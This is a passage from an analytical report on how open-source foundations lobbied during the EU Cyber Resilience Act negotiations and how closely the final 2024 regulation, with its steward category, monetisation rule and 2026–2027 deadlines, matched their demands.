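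Van Gulik, who was more pessimistic, announced that Apache would concentrate on the Council's version because the Council's text usually prevails in trilogues. He asked readers to help find executives of firms at the larger end of the small and medium-sized range who could explain the effects to their own governments. He also recommended sending ITRE members polite messages in their own languages, preferably from someone with political or economic standing, such as a chief executive.

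### Contacts during the trilogues

The trilogues started after the summer break. In October, several weeks in, Milinkovich expected to learn little before the final text came out, unless somebody leaked it. When heise Developer asked whether the delegation offered in the April letter had met the Commission, he said that no official or representative delegation of the foundations had done so, but that there had been "numerous discussions, formal and informal". He felt that policymakers were listening to the foundations but was not sure that they understood.

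His answer concerned only the Commission. In his December post, he wrote that Eclipse had also dealt with Parliament, with the Council through the Spanish presidency, and with many policymakers in national governments. In early 2024, van Gulik gave a similar list for the wider group of foundations and companies in *Update on EU Software Regulation*, and put the number of national governments at "25-odd", which would be nearly every member state. That number fits van Gulik's plan to work on the Council, but it combines the contacts of many organisations, and he did not say who had met which government or when.

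Eclipse, Apache, OSI and the Linux Foundation are missing from the only official list of contacts with the rapporteur, Danti. The list, which he attached to his report, names 78 organisations and people who had given him input before the committee vote, including OpenForum Europe, FSFE, GitHub, Microsoft, Siemens, Huawei and many trade associations. The four missing organisations may still have had contact with him, since he drew up the list voluntarily, and OpenForum Europe may have passed on their views. Van Gulik's account of 7 July suggests that the list is incomplete, because he wrote that rapporteurs had made their intentions clear to Apache, but he may have meant their staff or the rapporteurs of other committees.

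Drafts reached the coalition even though the trilogues took place behind closed doors. The Drupal Association wrote that for several months various groups within the EU had shared versions of the text and asked for comments. Its post discusses the "open source steward", a category for organisations that support open-source projects without being their manufacturers. The recitals on open source that Parliament and the Council adopted in July do not mention stewards, so participants in OpenForum Europe's calls had seen newer wording before the public could.

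They liked having separate duties for stewards but worried about how the drafters had defined the role. A foundation may host a project without having authority over its developers, so the law could hold it responsible for decisions it does not control. They had similar doubts about "decentralised", the word Parliament had used in its test for non-commercial projects, and proposed ways to define "collaborative" projects. They mainly wanted to keep the law from imposing duties or fines on groups that have no formal legal ties to one another and do not own the software.

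The organisations also asked lawmakers not to tie duties to how often a project releases new versions, which mattered to Eclipse because it publishes several hundred releases a year. They wanted a definition of commercial activity that would not penalise foundations for having mature development processes or raising money well.

### The agreement of 30 November

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the night of Thursday 30 November. Danti's political group published a statement the next day (Aziz-Rohlje, 2023, *Renew Europe led Cyber Resilience Act to become new international point*), in which he said that the negotiators had "addressed the concerns of the open-source community". Morten Løkkegaard, who had drafted IMCO's opinion, spoke more cautiously of "special considerations for specific open-source projects".

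The full text was not yet public. ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* illustrated the change with a passage from the Commission's 2022 draft of recital 10, which the foundations had spent a year opposing. But OpenForum Europe's director, Nummelin Carlberg (2023), quoted two sentences of the agreed text in *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* on 4 December. One was the Council's instruction to disregard how the software had been developed and financed, with "mere" added before "circumstances". The other, new since July, said that supplying open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise is not a commercial activity. He thanked officials and staff of all three institutions for their discussions with the community.

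It is hard to establish how much the coalition contributed to this wording. Lasota wrote that exchanges during the trilogues led to substantial changes on open source, but he cited *What I learned in Brussels*, a retrospective by Aertsen, who had taken part in the campaign. It describes lessons from the effort and does not recount the negotiating sessions. The Council had also adopted the sentence on development and financing before the trilogues began, so the coalition could have helped to defend it during the negotiations but not to introduce it.

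The steward category and the sentence on monetisation more likely reflect the coalition's influence in the autumn, because they appeared after July. Van Gulik credited policymakers with introducing stewards but did not say which institution had proposed them. The participants' accounts also leave out which arguments persuaded the Spanish presidency, and whether Parliament gave up its tests on employees and donations willingly or in exchange for something else. Parliament and the Commission publish registers of some meetings with lobbyists, which could confirm that individual meetings took place but not whether they changed a negotiator's mind.

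## How closely did the final law match the coalition's demands?

The final CRA is dated 23 October 2024 and entered into force that December, but most of its duties start in December 2027. Recital 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the rule that matters most to foundations, which is that providing open-source software does not count as a commercial activity if its manufacturer does not monetise it.

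Money or code from companies, which had worried foundations, therefore does not by itself make a project commercial. Neither do regular releases, which Milinkovich had listed in January 2023 as a reason to think that Eclipse was a commercial manufacturer. Under recital 20, hosting code in an open repository does not in itself place it on the market, which largely settles Kolkman's question about GitHub.

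Recital 15 still lists signs of commercial activity, such as selling support for more than it costs or accepting donations that exceed the project's costs. Donations do not count if the recipient does not intend to make a profit. Under recital 18, a non-profit's development of open-source software is also not commercial if the organisation must spend all earnings after costs on non-profit objectives.

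That sentence probably protects a charity like NLnet Labs, which sells support contracts, even if the charity makes a surplus on them. A cautious lawyer could still see a risk, because the sentence exempts "development" while the rest of the recital makes supply the test, and recital 15 treats support sold above cost as a sign of commercial supply.

OSI and OpenForum Europe had asked lawmakers to move the exemption into an article, but the monetisation rule stayed in a recital. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, point out that Article 3 does not define monetisation, regular contributions or financial assistance. Authorities and courts will have to interpret these terms.

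### What a steward has to do

The final law covers foundations as open-source software stewards. Article 3(14), which Lasota quotes, defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to the development of specific open-source products "intended for commercial activities" and ensures their viability. A company can also be a steward, since recital 19 includes organisations that publish open-source software "in a business context".

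Article 24 requires stewards to:

- document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities;
- cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the CRA;
- report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents.

Ruohonen and Timmers consider these duties light and think most large foundations already have suitable policies. They expect more trouble with reporting, because foundations mostly help develop software rather than run it and so may have little evidence of attacks. Article 64(10)(b) exempts stewards from fines. Lasota says authorities can still ensure that a steward corrects a breach, but Ruohonen and Timmers have some doubt that this is a sufficient deterrent.

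Under these rules, if companies write and fund an image library that a foundation gives away, the foundation has no manufacturer's duties for it but is probably its steward. Under Parliament's July text, the companies' code and yearly donations could have made the library commercial. Now, if those companies also build the library into products they sell, recital 19 treats their support as a sign that it is intended for commercial use, which only helps to make the foundation a steward.

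### The seven requests

The April letter contained four requests and the September letter three.

| Request | Outcome | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| April: recognise what is particular about open source and avoid accidental harm | Unmonetised software is outside the manufacturer's rules, and stewards have lighter duties | Largely |
| April: consult the community during the negotiations | Foundations had contacts with the institutions, but open-source businesses complained of refusals | Partly |
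| April: allow for different ways of developing software | Authorities disregard how people develop and fund it | Largely |
| April: set up a permanent channel for future laws | No such channel, but standards bodies must involve the community in work on the CRA | Partly |
| September: hold only commercial suppliers legally responsible, not the non-profit | Manufacturers carry the main duties, while stewards have three duties and face no fines | Largely |
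| September: recognise that non-profits may choose to coordinate compliance | The steward's duties are compulsory, but security attestations are voluntary | Partly |
| September: let the community reuse CE marking and compliance work | Stewards may not affix the marking, though attestations could allow some reuse | Mostly not |

The April requests were so general that lawmakers could meet them in many ways. The final law's detailed provisions on development practices, at least, help Eclipse. Recital 37 still allows unfinished software to be available only for as long as testing takes, a limit that had threatened the nightly builds Eclipse projects leave online. But the limit applies to manufacturers, so it should not affect a project that nobody monetises.

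The September signatories wanted the non-profit to have no legal responsibility at all, but the final law gives stewards some duties. The Open Source Initiative had wanted the law to exclude everything before commercial deployment, and it overstated the result when it announced that lawmakers had "accepted and implemented" its recommendation. Foundations do not have to apply the CE marking, but stewards have duties well before anyone deploys the software.

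The signatories had written that non-profits "may accept" the coordinating role. Under the final law, an organisation that meets the definition of a steward is one whether it wants to be or not. However, the law does not require stewards to organise their members' compliance work, the task the signatories wanted to keep optional.

The final law did least to meet the coalition's request to reuse compliance work. Recital 19 bars stewards from putting the CE marking on the software they support because they do not have a manufacturer's obligations. A company that sells a component can put the marking on it, and under recital 34 another company can check for that marking before using the component. Companies can therefore reuse each other's compliance work, but a foundation cannot attach a company's marking to the free version of the component.

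The nearest substitute is in Article 25, which allows the Commission to create voluntary security attestation programmes. Under Recital 21, developers, companies that use the software, other users and public administrations should all be able to start or pay for an attestation, so one company could pay for an assessment of a library that hundreds of others use. But the Commission does not have to create a programme, and each manufacturer would still be responsible for its whole product.

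The final law kept the duty on manufacturers to report flaws to maintainers. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell whoever maintains it, deal with the flaw and, where applicable, share its fix. Ruohonen and Timmers write that many open-source lobbyists missed the importance of this duty, but the September signatories had welcomed it.

The organisations behind EDRi's June letter on vulnerability reporting got less of what they asked for. The law kept the 24-hour reporting deadline. A national response team can, in exceptional circumstances, delay passing a report to its counterparts, for example if sharing it would create an imminent high risk. Ruohonen and Timmers think the conditions are loose enough to cover most cases. They also note that the CRA doesn't protect people from criminal or civil liability for disclosing vulnerabilities.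 The signatories had wanted this protection for researchers acting in good faith.

### Dialogue after the law was agreed

Much of the dialogue that the April signatories had asked for began after the negotiations ended. In April 2024 Eclipse and six other foundations (Apache, Blender, OpenSSL, PHP, Python and Rust) announced that they would develop common specifications for secure software development, based on existing open-source practice. In September Eclipse launched the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group to continue this work. *The EU Cyber Resilience Act and Software Standards* (Vilas Gomez, 2026) describes the group as open to foundations, maintainers, vendors, users and package managers. The group aims to write specifications that lawmakers can recognise through the official standards organisations.

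Those organisations matter because the law presumes that a product complies if its manufacturer follows the relevant harmonised European standards. The Commission asked for 41 of them. Its request mentions the open-source community three times:

- Recital 8 calls for coordination between technical committees, with particular attention to the community's needs.
- Article 3(2) requires the draft work programme to set out how the community will take part, where relevant.
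- Article 5(5b) requires the standards organisations to report evidence that they have made this possible.

Vilas Gomez, who works for OpenForum Europe, calls the explicit references a novelty. The duty to provide evidence is firmer than a general promise to consult, but it applies only to standards for one law, and its effect depends on the community finding people to attend. Open-source projects have rarely taken part in standards work, partly because of standards organisations' rules on intellectual property, and Vilas Gomez reports that participants want public funding. Eclipse has joined ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations, and applied for liaison status with the other two, CEN and CENELEC.

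### Where things stood in late 2026

Reporting was the first major duty to take effect. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

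Stewards do not have to report yet. In the timetable reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), Article 14, which covers manufacturers' reports, applies early, but Article 24, which gives stewards their reporting duty, does not. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) accordingly gives 11 December 2027 as the starting date for all the steward requirements. Until then, the new rules will mostly affect foundations when a manufacturer traces an attack to one of their components and asks for help.

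The Commission took longer to explain who was covered. It published a set of frequently asked questions in December 2025 and draft guidance in March 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The final guidance followed on 27 July, less than seven weeks before the reporting deadline. It covers open-source software and contains 67 practical examples, but is not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Under the guidance, as summarised in Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, freely available open-source software is generally out of scope unless someone markets it as part of a commercial activity.

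The Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group has become a source of advice, and its website, which Eclipse pays for, carries the Commission's answers alongside its own. In a draft answer in its *Open source projects* (2025), the group explained when individuals were out of scope, but said that foundations and other organisations would have to wait for clarification from the Commission. Foundations were therefore still unsure of their position well after the co-legislators had agreed the text.

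Standards are also running late for manufacturers who want to rely on them. According to the timeline in the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, public review of some product-specific standards starts in August 2026 and further standards arrive on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties apply. In September 2026 Eclipse released free tools from OCCTET, an EU-funded project, to help small firms list their software components, address vulnerabilities and prepare compliance documents (Loungou, 2026, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare for the EU*). Shared tools give companies some of the savings that the September signatories had hoped to get from reusing compliance work.

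In June 2026, OpenSSF warned that 66% of practitioners were still "unready and unaware" of the compliance deadline (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*). This lack of awareness matters less for volunteers, most of whom have no duties under the law, than for small companies that sell open-source software and may not realise they count as manufacturers under it.

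### How much credit the coalition deserves

Lasota makes the strong claim that open-source organisations together "galvanised broad changes in the text of the law". He has ties to the campaign, having worked on legal affairs for the FSFE, which lobbied on the CRA, and he thanks Alexander Sander, an FSFE policy specialist, for comments on the chapter. He argues mainly from the order of events, in which the organisations objected and talked to lawmakers before the text changed.

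He also counts 57 mentions of free and open-source software in the final law, across ten recitals and thirteen articles, whereas the proposal dealt with it in recital 10. This is good evidence that lawmakers paid attention, but it does not show who persuaded them. Some of the mentions impose duties on stewards, which the coalition's letters had not requested.

Ruohonen and Timmers are more cautious. They observe that the proposal was stricter than the final law and conclude that "perhaps" the lobbying was successful. They also suspect that warnings about blocking open-source downloads in Europe may have been an aggressive lobbying tactic.

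National governments may deserve much of the credit, since the Council's July 2023 text already disregarded how people develop and fund software. Governments also had their own reasons for other changes. Ruohonen and Timmers say the rules on sharing vulnerability reports were loosened because some companies and member states feared that sensitive information would spread too widely.

Industry was also lobbying. FOSS Force reported that four trade associations, including the Software Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sent joint recommendations on 11 July 2023. That was probably too late to have much effect on the Council's negotiating text, which came two days later, but the associations may have made the same points earlier. Many large companies belong to foundations and build products on their code, so they had their own interest in keeping foundations out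 of scope.

The sentence on regular releases is the best sign of the coalition's own influence. It matches a concern that participants in OpenForum Europe's calls had raised. Companies that sell software had little reason to raise it, because they would count as commercial suppliers however often they released new versions.

The steward category looks more like a compromise. In July 2023 officials had told Apache that they meant to cover foundations, while the September signatories wanted non-profits to have no legal responsibility. The co-legislators covered foundations but gave them few duties and exempted them from fines.

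### Small firms, small users and unpaid maintainers

Companies that sell open-source software gained much less than the foundations. A small firm that gives its program away but profits from support contracts can still count as a manufacturer, with nearly all the duties that Milinkovich had feared would fall on Eclipse. In its press release on the deal, OpenForum Europe acknowledged that the CRA remained a challenge for businesses that make money from software.

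Stéfane Fermigier, co-chair of CNLL, one of the April signatories, was angrier. In *Lost in Legislation*, Fermigier (2024) wrote that the officials responsible had stayed away from a Commission workshop on open source in late 2022 and refused many meeting requests from the sector's business representatives. He also complained that lawmakers had left out the Commission's own open-source office, which already had the community's trust. In his view, officials at FOSDEM in 2024 were wrong to blame open-source groups for being disorganised.

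Fermigier's claim that these groups were never properly consulted is hard to reconcile with Milinkovich's statement that all three institutions had been open to Eclipse's contributions. Both may be describing their own experience accurately, since a foundation with policy staff in Brussels had better access than a small company. Fermigier does not name the officials or say when the refused requests were made, so his account is difficult to check. But the final law is consistent with his complaint, because it contains a special category for foundations and no comparable one for small open-source businesses.

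Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used operating system, worried about people who use open-source software commercially on a small scale. Open-source projects do not have to provide a CE marking, so a sole trader who sells computers with Debian installed may have to work out whether they are now responsible for the software. Experts told OSI that using such a system in a business was unlikely to require a CE marking for the system itself, but OSI still wanted the Commission to clarify what "making available on the market" means for these users.

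The law also does little to fund open-source maintenance. In a December 2023 Eclipse Foundation post, Milinkovich offered the "optimistic hypothesis" that companies that must meet security rules will invest in the projects they depend on, since fixing a component once is cheaper than repeating the work in hundreds of products. He admitted that projects lacked the resources to do this work themselves.

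The CRA gives companies an incentive to pay the maintainers of the open-source components they use, but does not require it. Under recital 34, a manufacturer can check a component by looking at its history of security updates, searching a vulnerability database or running extra tests, none of which requires paying the maintainer. It could also replace the component or keep its own patched copy. Manufacturers must list the components in their products but do not have to publish the list, so maintainers may never learn which companies rely on their work and could be asked to help fund it.
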